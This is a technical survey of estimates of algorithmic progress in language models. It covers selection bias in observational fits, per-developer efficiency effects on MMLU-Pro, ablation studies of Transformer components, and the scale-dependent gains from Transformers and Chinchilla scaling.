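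The estimate of 6× comes from a slope fitted to twelve models from one company, because each Llama family has only four. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Using every model gives far more data, but if the researcher ignores dates, the slope is too steep, since later models have better software as well as more compute. The resulting estimate of 2.7× is therefore probably too low. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models and the Qwen 2.5 family to the main method, the estimate fell only slightly, from 6× to 5×.

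They also tracked the models with the highest b at any time, rather than the most capable models, and got 9× a year. The most capable models do not always have the best software, because a developer can reach the frontier by spending more.

### When good software and large training runs go together

A more basic objection is that Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation uses the same software quality for every developer in a given year. But some developers have better software than others, and they know this from small experiments before they decide how much compute and data to use. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction.

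Suppose the developers with the most data also have the best software. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation has no term for differences in software within a year, so the whole advantage appears as an effect of data. This overstates the value of data and therefore understates the yearly gain from software, which is measured as an equivalent amount of data.

The opposite happens if developers with good software use less data. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic has much better algorithms than xAI and can release a better model with a modest amount of data. If Anthropic cares only about being ahead, it has no reason to use more. Models trained on little data then do surprisingly well, which makes data look less valuable than it is and software progress look faster than it is.

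Whitfill tested the size of the effect in simulations that used the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. In the simulations, data efficiency truly improved by 45% a year. The method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much software quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

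Some evidence suggests that the real bias makes progress look too fast. In experiments that vary the data while keeping the algorithms fixed, the exponent β in the scaling law is about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Since the pace of software progress is the yearly fall in loss divided by β, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. The factor applies to the growth rate, so a gain of 3× a year would shrink to e^(ln 3 / 9) ≈ 1.13× a year.

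Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Even so, Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

Estimating k within a family removes much of this problem, because the models being compared share the same software. That method still gave 6× a year, far above 1.13×. Fitting all models and their dates at once, which is open to Whitfill's objection, gave 20×. The growth rate from that fit is ln 20 / ln 6 ≈ 1.7 times as high, a difference in the direction Whitfill suspected but much smaller than ninefold. This comparison is weak evidence, because the Llama 3.1 family alone also gives 20× and the two calculations cover different sets of models. Whitfill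 would prefer to solve the problem with experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithms themselves.

### Missing data and unreliable scores

Developers of the best models rarely publish their training compute, so every dataset lacks many important models. OpenAI's o1, for example, might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but Scher had no reliable estimate for it. With so few models, one unusual pair can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Researchers use medians or discard obvious outliers to make the central estimate more stable, but this does not make up for the missing models.

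Test scores may also rise faster than real ability if developers train their models to do well on popular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine tests on which large developers had reported their own results with ten on which they had not. Models rated 0.12 higher on the capability scale when measured with the reported tests, a difference equal to between two and three months of progress at the frontier but not statistically significant.

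Such a bias affects the estimated pace only if it grows over time. If developers had gained the whole 0.12 over two years, for instance, the true rise in b would be 0.237 a year and the estimate would fall from 5.9× to 4.1×. So benchmark targeting could plausibly account for part of the measured gain, but probably not most of it. The test would miss targeting that raises scores equally on both groups of benchmarks.

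A single capability score also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the organisation's capability index, which uses the same method. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. The measured rate of progress therefore depends partly on which skills the tests cover.

Post-training causes a different kind of error. The 2024 study left it out by measuring only how well models predict text. Later studies use test scores, which include the benefits of post-training, but their compute figures mostly leave out the compute it used. They therefore attribute to better software some improvements that came from more compute. Scher thinks the error is small, because post-training probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the great majority of the models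 in the data. It would be larger for models such as Grok 4. A model whose post-training used as much compute as its pretraining would look twice as efficient as it was.

### What the latest estimates add

Anson Ho considered all these studies together, and his best guess is that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Most of the estimates he reviewed for Epoch AI cover mainly pretraining, and he went above the usual 3× to allow for recent gains from post-training. He trusted the general finding of several-fold progress each year because different methods gave similar results, and figures from AI companies and comparisons of individual pairs of models were consistent with it. He put little weight on any exact number and said his own might change from day to day.

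He also gave a reason to doubt that algorithms alone account for the 10×. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10× a year it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models are fairly similar in design. Better training data must explain part of the difference, and innovations that become more valuable as training runs grow may also contribute.

The most recent pooled estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is much lower, at 2.5× a year, with a range from about 1.5× to 7.5×. Half the weight goes to a study of how fast the price of running open-weight models has fallen at a fixed level of performance. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, that study found a gain of 3.2× a year. The other half is split equally among the 2024 language-model study, Erdil and Besiroglu's image study, and an estimate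 of only about 1.1× a year that excludes all gains that depend on scale.

Tadepalli's 2.5× is compatible with Anson Ho's 10× because the two figures estimate different things. Tadepalli wants to know how quickly a fixed stock of chips could do more research work if AI models did the research, which depends more on inference efficiency than on training efficiency. The 2.5× estimate contains little new data, and two of its four sources predate the reasoning models. Still, the choice of rate matters a lot in Tadepalli's simulations of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. Uncertainty about the rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

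Tadepalli also calculates software's share of the growth in capability. It is 40% with the 2024 study's 8.4-month halving time, 46% with a later estimate of about 3.6× a year, and 52% with the results of *A Rosetta Stone*. Compute accounts for the remaining 48% to 60%.

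## What sets one developer's models apart from another's

An industry-wide rate of software progress averages over differences between firms. A rival with the same compute can soon match any model if every developer can use the best methods, but a firm that keeps some methods to itself will keep producing better models than others do with equal compute. To measure both shared and private progress, Mertens and colleagues attributed differences in MMLU-Pro scores across the 809 models in their sample to four causes: training compute, progress shared by all developers, the lasting advantages of a single developer (its "secret sauce"), and whatever was peculiar to one model.

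### From a test score to a compute factor

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so guessing alone earns about 10%. Mertens and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero, and then converted each score y into log-odds:

Y = ln(y / (1 − y))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. The conversion is useful because extra compute raises a score by less and less as it nears 100%, while the log-odds rise at a roughly steady pace with each multiplication of compute. They then fitted this equation:

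Y = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. Another tenfold increase lifts it to 83%. Models released in the same period share a period effect, and there are three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. Ten developers each have their own developer effect, which applies to all their models. The other developers are grouped into three by how much compute their models use, and developer effects are measured relative to the group with the smallest models. The model effect is what the other terms don't explain.

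The following formula converts an effect into a compute-equivalent gain, here called the compute factor M:

M = 10^(effect / compute coefficient)

For example, models from the last period had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first period with the same compute and developer, so the factor for shared progress is 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5.

### Progress that all developers shared

Measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, 7.5× comes to about 3.5× a year, close to the usual estimate of 3×. But the result changes greatly with the choice of models. The factors below follow from the study's coefficients:

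| Models | Number | Compute coefficient | Effect of the last period | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.307 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 0.257 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51× |

The 2.2× and 1.7× figures are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51× is high largely because the effect is divided by a low compute coefficient. That coefficient may be low because compute adds less to the scores of large models, or because the study overstated how much compute the largest ones used, which would make compute look less useful than it is.

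The small developers may also explain why progress looks more shared in the full sample than among the major developers alone. Many of their models are fine-tuned versions of someone else's. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models are built on 211 base models. When Meta releases a better base model, dozens of small developers can improve their models at once, and this appears in the regression as shared progress.

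The timing is also odd. In the full sample, the effect rose to 0.702 between the first period and the second, and did not rise further in the third.

### Advantages of one developer

In a Shapley decomposition, developer effects explain 14–18% of the differences in scores across models, while compute explains 32% in the full sample and 45% among major developers. Shared progress explains only 3–10%, because the factor of 7.5 it contributed is small compared with the variation in compute. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

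Each developer's compute factor, relative to the small developers, follows from its effect:

| Developer | Developer effect | Compute factor | Clearly different from small developers (5% level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61× | yes |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 61× | yes |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 23× | yes |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13× | no |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10× | no |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9× | no |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 7× | yes |
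| Google | 0.627 | 6× | yes |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5× | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3× | no |

The widely quoted 61× gap is between the most efficient firms and a group of small developers. The largest gap between any two of the ten named developers is about 27×, between Nvidia and DeepSeek.

The evidence is very weak for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which keep their best methods and models private. OpenAI's effect has a standard error of 0.692, so its compute factor could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 550. The precise estimates are mostly for developers that release their models' parameters and often describe their methods too. So the study shows that some developers are more efficient than others, but not that secrecy is the reason.

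Part of the advantage also comes from larger models whose compute the study does not count. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger models. Epoch AI has asked whether a small model's training compute should include that of the larger model that generated its data. Including it would reduce Nvidia's and Microsoft's leads somewhat.

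Models from the same firm differ in efficiency almost as much as firms do. After removing the effects of compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a test of competition mathematics, the gap was 186-fold. They suggest that experiments, specialisation and fine-tuning explain the differences, though the figures also include errors in the compute estimates. If a firm's models really varied this much, it could not count on its methods to keep it ahead.

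### What the equation says about the frontier

To explain how the best models improved, Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They made a second comparison for efficiency below the frontier, between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. These two models scored about the same, 16.6% and 18.0%, but Minitron used a fiftieth of the compute. Each number is a contribution to the change in log-odds:

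| Contribution | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The first column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

At the frontier, the extra compute alone would have more than accounted for the improvement. Below the frontier, shared progress and the switch from Google to Nvidia contributed about equally to offsetting the drop in compute. Including small developers raises the compute saving from 50-fold to about 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, these savings equal about 6× and 60× a year, so the choice of developers alone can produce most of the range found in other studies of catch-up progress. The 50-fold saving excludes the compute Nvidia used to train the model from which it made Minitron.

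The 77% and 88% shares for compute at the frontier, which Mertens and colleagues summarize as 80–90%, come from a separate calculation. They are shares of each model's whole score, not of the improvement from one model to the other, so they depend on the compute level chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients give both percentages if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

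### Other starting points and other compute estimates

OpenAI released a better model than Llama 2 70B, GPT-4, four months earlier, in March 2023. MMLU-Pro did not exist yet, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the older MMLU test. The leading models of early to mid-2024 still scored 86–87% on that test, according to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the newer one. One of them, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro, according to the software vendor Klu. Llama 2 70B scored about 37% before the adjustment for guessing. If GPT-4 was about as good as GPT-4 Turbo, measuring from GPT-4 instead of Llama 2 70B cuts the improvement to be explained from 2.5 to 1.3.

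The figure at the other end of the comparison is even less certain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, which Mertens and colleagues estimate at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. For large proprietary models, they relied on the *Models Table* of the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimate for GPT-4.5 is 5.4 trillion parameters. They acknowledge that these figures are very uncertain, but used them to avoid leaving out important frontier models.

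Such guesses can be far off. The public table lists xAI's Grok-3 at 928 billion parameters, but xAI's chief executive later said it had 3 trillion. The table's compiler, Alan D. Thompson, says the paid version had the right number. The table also counts every parameter of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Putting the full count into the formula 6 × parameters × tokens overstates the compute.

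Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4.5 are much lower. Its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, a low-precision figure inferred from test scores. That method is a poor guide here because it depends on an assumption about how efficient the model's software was. The hardware provides a better check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, that gives between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a midpoint on a logarithmic scale of about 2.6 × 10²⁶. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days would have had to work at 2.8 times their 16-bit peak speed, or 1.4 times their 8-bit peak, to reach 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

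Compute's share of the improvement can be recalculated for each starting point and each estimate, keeping the coefficient at 0.789:

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Share from compute, starting at Llama 2 70B | Share from compute, starting at GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ (used in the study) | 115% | 137% |
| 2.6 × 10²⁶ (from the hardware) | 78% | 66% |
| 6.4 × 10²⁵ (from test scores) | 59% | 29% |

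These shares are rough. If the largest models used less compute than the study assumes, a new fit would probably give a higher coefficient and restore some of compute's share. Compute still looks like the largest single cause in most of the cases, but the claim that it could explain all the progress at the frontier depends on an estimate that is almost certainly too high.

The model effect of −1.3 supports the same conclusion. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4.5 was more than 40 times less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. With compute of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the effect shrinks to about −0.4.

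OpenAI's description of GPT-4.5 does not suggest an unusually inefficient model either. OpenAI credited the model to more compute and data "along with architecture and optimization innovations". The first version of its safety documentation claimed a tenfold improvement in efficiency, but OpenAI later removed the claim, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet*. The claim may have referred to running the model rather than training it.

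### The check without guessed compute

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. The top scorer of the last period was then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%. Compute contributed +1.5 to the improvement, shared progress +0.7, the developer −0.3 and the model −0.7. These add up to +1.2, but the printed total is +2.5, the same as in the main analysis, and the scores of the two models being compared imply about +1.8. At least one entry must be wrong. If the +1.5 is right and the total is 1.8, compute explains about 80% of the improvement, which would support the main result.

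However, the +1.5 depends on a compute figure of 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek V3, which seems to mistakenly count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only those used for each token. The model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10^25.8. Counting only the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP does not include DeepSeek V3. With the lower figure, compute contributes about +0.5, roughly a quarter of the improvement. The same miscount could explain why DeepSeek, known for training cheaply, comes last among the ten developers.

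The study leaves out ten reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, because the data do not record the compute they use while reasoning. Including them made frontier progress depend less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The data also stop five months before GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

### Knowledge tests and mathematics tests

MMLU-Pro may favour compute, because it rewards broad knowledge, which larger models have more of. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared it with five other tests. They used about 5,000 existing results for open-weight models and tested more than 2,000 further models themselves, with releases up to March 2026. For each test, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They fitted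 this limit to models from one period and checked whether it still held for models from the next.

The boundary hardly moved on MMLU-Pro and three other tests. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro was about 56%. By Mertens and colleagues' coefficient, a 3× gain in efficiency would have raised that to about 65% within a year, and many newer models would have scored above the old boundary. Mertens and colleagues likewise found no shared progress between their last two periods. The nearly unchanged boundary suggests that better methods have done little since mid-2024 to raise the highest MMLU-Pro scores that open-weight models reach with a given amount of compute.

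The boundary kept rising in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest releases in their data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of both gains came from compute, since developers now train models of that size on far more text. The difference between the tests probably reflects post-training, which improves mathematics much more than knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, models score close to the boundary after pretraining alone. Leaked test questions could also raise mathematics scores, but a comparison of 90 models on an older and a newer mathematics test showed no clear sign of this.

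Mertens and colleagues' own results for MATH Level 5 are closer to their MMLU-Pro results. Shared progress rises from 7.5× to 11×, and compute's share of the best model's score falls slightly over time, from 75% to 73%, whereas it grew on MMLU-Pro. Their data end before most of the recent progress in mathematics. MMLU-Pro has little room left to show progress of any kind. The top score on LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro* leaderboard in 2026 was 89.6%, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.5 early in 2025.

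Among the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the mathematics boundary rose mainly for those with the most compute and hardly at all for small ones. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same pattern by letting the compute coefficient differ between periods. The coefficient rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, which is consistent with newer methods helping large training runs most, but increases this small could be due to chance.

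## Removing innovations one at a time, and why scale changes the result

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows which change made one more efficient than another. Researchers can test a single change with an ablation, in which they replace one component of a modern training recipe with its older version and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. If it needs 1.5 times as much, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 at that scale.

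Gundlach and colleagues used ablations, removing innovations one at a time, to find what produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain estimated in the 2024 study of language models. In small models, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the rest to a new type of network and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. The benefit of both changes grows with training compute.

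### How a developer tests a change

AI developers run the same kind of experiment to decide what goes into their next model. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, describes its procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It first trains a "ladder" of models with the existing recipe, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token). It then fits a scaling law to their losses, with training compute C, a floor c and a negative exponent b:

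L = a × C^b + c

Reflection then trains the ladder again with one change. Solving the formula for compute shows how much the old recipe would have needed to reach the new loss, and dividing by the compute actually used gives the gain:

gain = (1/C) × ((L − c) / a)^(1/b)

Reflection adopts a change if the gain is reliably above 1 at every size and the change does not harm stability or test results. It treats differences under 5% as noise. It occasionally trains the next larger model with many proposed changes at once, to find out early whether they interfere with one another.

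Reflection found that it could learn little from models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Academic researchers usually cannot afford to train larger ones. The biggest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters.

### Small gains that do not multiply

For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each version, then compared how much compute each needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

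| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network | Normalisation after each block | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
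| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, and position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens. An activation function is a non-linear step that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships.

If innovations worked independently, their gains would multiply, so a 2× gain and a 3× gain would make 6×. In these experiments, the combined gains were well below the product of the separate ones. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components at once, which brought it close to the original 2017 design. Based on the separate ablations, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Moving from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9× gain,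 compared with the 21.7× expected from multiplying the separate gains.

They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts were not designed for it. Similarly, removing one component from a modern recipe can make that component seem more valuable than it is.

How far the combined gain falls short depends on how it is measured. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), three changes together gave a gain of 3.48×, close to the 3.65× predicted by multiplying their separate gains. In both sets of experiments, the combined gain in small models was nowhere near a factor of thousands.

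### Why the Transformer pulls ahead as compute grows

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, which has to hold any earlier information the network will use later. A Transformer's attention mechanism lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the input.

Attention makes long texts more useful to the model. Kaplan and colleagues found that Transformers improve faster than LSTMs as they get larger. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to Transformers' use of long contexts, plausibly because larger models can learn to use more distant information, which an LSTM may already have lost.

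Transformers can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. This makes very large training runs practical, but it mainly saves time rather than arithmetic operations, so a comparison in FLOP doesn't measure the benefit.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at a range of sizes and fitted the same equation to each, with a floor of 1.9:

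loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

| Network | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Transformers have the higher exponents, so their loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the modern Transformer's advantage, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute the LSTM would need. The ratio between the two amounts of compute grows in proportion to

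C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The fitted curves put it at roughly 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 15× at 10¹⁶.

An innovation like this is scale-dependent, meaning that its gain changes with compute, while a scale-invariant innovation gives the same gain at every scale. The smaller changes made since 2017 are close to scale-invariant. The exponents for the Retro and modern Transformers differ so little that ten times the compute multiplies the gain by only about 1.1. Switching the optimizer from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW also left the exponent nearly unchanged.

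### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake. Since training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, a developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. In the version that Gundlach and colleagues use, the rule is:

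parameters = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

tokens = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

With ten times the compute, a developer who followed this rule would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis with larger models and more careful training. They found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model trained that way. By this analysis, GPT-3 and other large models of the time had been trained on too little data for their size, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

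Later researchers traced the error to three features of the 2020 experiments: the models were small, the parameter count left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and short training runs used the same warm-up period as long ones.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the correction was worth. They took the loss equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for N parameters and D training tokens:

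L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

They put in the values that Kaplan's rule recommends, which gives the loss a developer following it would have reached. Then they worked out how much compute a well-balanced model would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from correct balance |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
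| 10²³ | 7.3× |

So the gain depends on scale even though neither the network nor the optimizer changes. It is close to zero at the scale where the two rules lead to the same model, and it grows as the models they lead to become more different. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake lasted two years because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

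### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to roughly 10²² FLOP, the compute that notable models used in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM. The shares below are logarithmic.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
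| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The remaining 2.6× is about what the small refinements (1.33×) and mixture-of-experts models (2×) would give together. The 2× comes from other researchers' results because mixture-of-experts models are hard to train at very small sizes.

This total is about a sixth or a seventh of the 22,000× that the 2024 study estimated. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the period Gundlach and colleagues use, it comes to about 2.1× a year, compared with 2.5× for the 2024 estimate. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could make up the difference.

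Commentators often quote higher totals from the paper's first version of November 2025, which gave 6,930× for 2023 and 21,400× for the larger training runs of 2025. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract still gives 6,930×, but the revised text of November 2026 roughly halves it. The share attributed to the two scale-dependent changes fell only from 89% to 88%, so the finding about which innovations mattered most is much more stable than the estimate of how much they achieved.

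### Progress depends on what it is measured against

When the gain from an innovation depends on scale, the apparent pace of progress also depends on scale, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that keep the same design from year to year, while each model uses more training compute than the last, following the historical trend.

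The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because an LSTM would fall further behind with every increase in compute. Over five years, this compounds to more than an elevenfold gain. The models are twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, in both the first year and the fifth, so there is no progress against that baseline.

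Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute the world saves by no longer using them. A developer in 2026 who wants to know whether methods are still improving needs a recent baseline, because an efficiency gain measured from 2012 can keep growing for years without anyone finding a better method.

The zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis from August 2026, cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. If the first is right, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense Transformers has also grown with scale. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360× to nearly 12,000×. However,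 Gundlach and colleagues consider the better ways of scaling these models too recent for the period they studied.

### Other experiments on scale dependence

Sanderson and colleagues had already divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at every size. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gave a gain of 20–50× and mixture-of-experts models 7–11×, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques they reviewed, such as rotary encoding and layer normalisation, gave about 1.7× each.

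They then tested several techniques in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
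| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation. Sparse attention limits each token to drawing on some of the earlier tokens, and FlashAttention does the usual calculation while moving less data on the chip.

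The attention techniques did improve with size, as the theory predicts, but only enough to match the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent techniques lost about half their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size, which does not fit their classification. The published results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, both attention techniques ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's own method should give a gain of at least 1, so either the losses or the gains must be wrong. With only two model sizes, these experiments are weak evidence about scaling in either direction.

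Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a change of architecture can alter the exponent. They added layers to a model partway through training, so it was small while learning simple patterns and deeper later. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. They then trained a model with eight times the largest compute used in their fits, and its loss fell on the predicted curve, where the saving was 1.8×. They project a saving of 2.7× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

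So researchers are still finding innovations whose benefit depends on scale, but this one has a much smaller effect than the Transformer. Its gain grows by less than a factor of two between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP. According to fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by more than that with a single tenfold increase in compute.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

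The 352× figure depends on extending a fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude, because no one has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP and the largest in these experiments used less than 10¹⁷. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called this "heroically extrapolating" and pointed out that the strength of the scale dependence might change with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the difference between the two exponents by making that difference 25% smaller or larger while keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485× to 35,860×, which includes the 2024 study's 22,000× but also values far below it. In every variant, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for most of the gain.

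The LSTM may be the weakest part of the comparison, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on how to scale LSTMs. The recommended recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Leaving it out lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that reduction is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, about the same as the whole 7.9× gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer.

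Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the scaling relationship. Their two-layer LSTMs did worse than their single-layer ones at every size they tested, but a single layer might not be best with a million times the compute. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for each architecture because poorly scaled settings produce a worse scaling law.

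Results from real systems in 2017 also suggest a smaller gap. Forethought reports that the first version of the paper put the Transformer's gain at about 91× at that year's compute. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20–50× from translation systems of the same period. There the Transformer was compared with the best available systems, including a group of convolutional networks, all stronger than a plain LSTM. The Transformer was therefore probably a smaller improvement over what developers would otherwise have used than the LSTM comparison implies.

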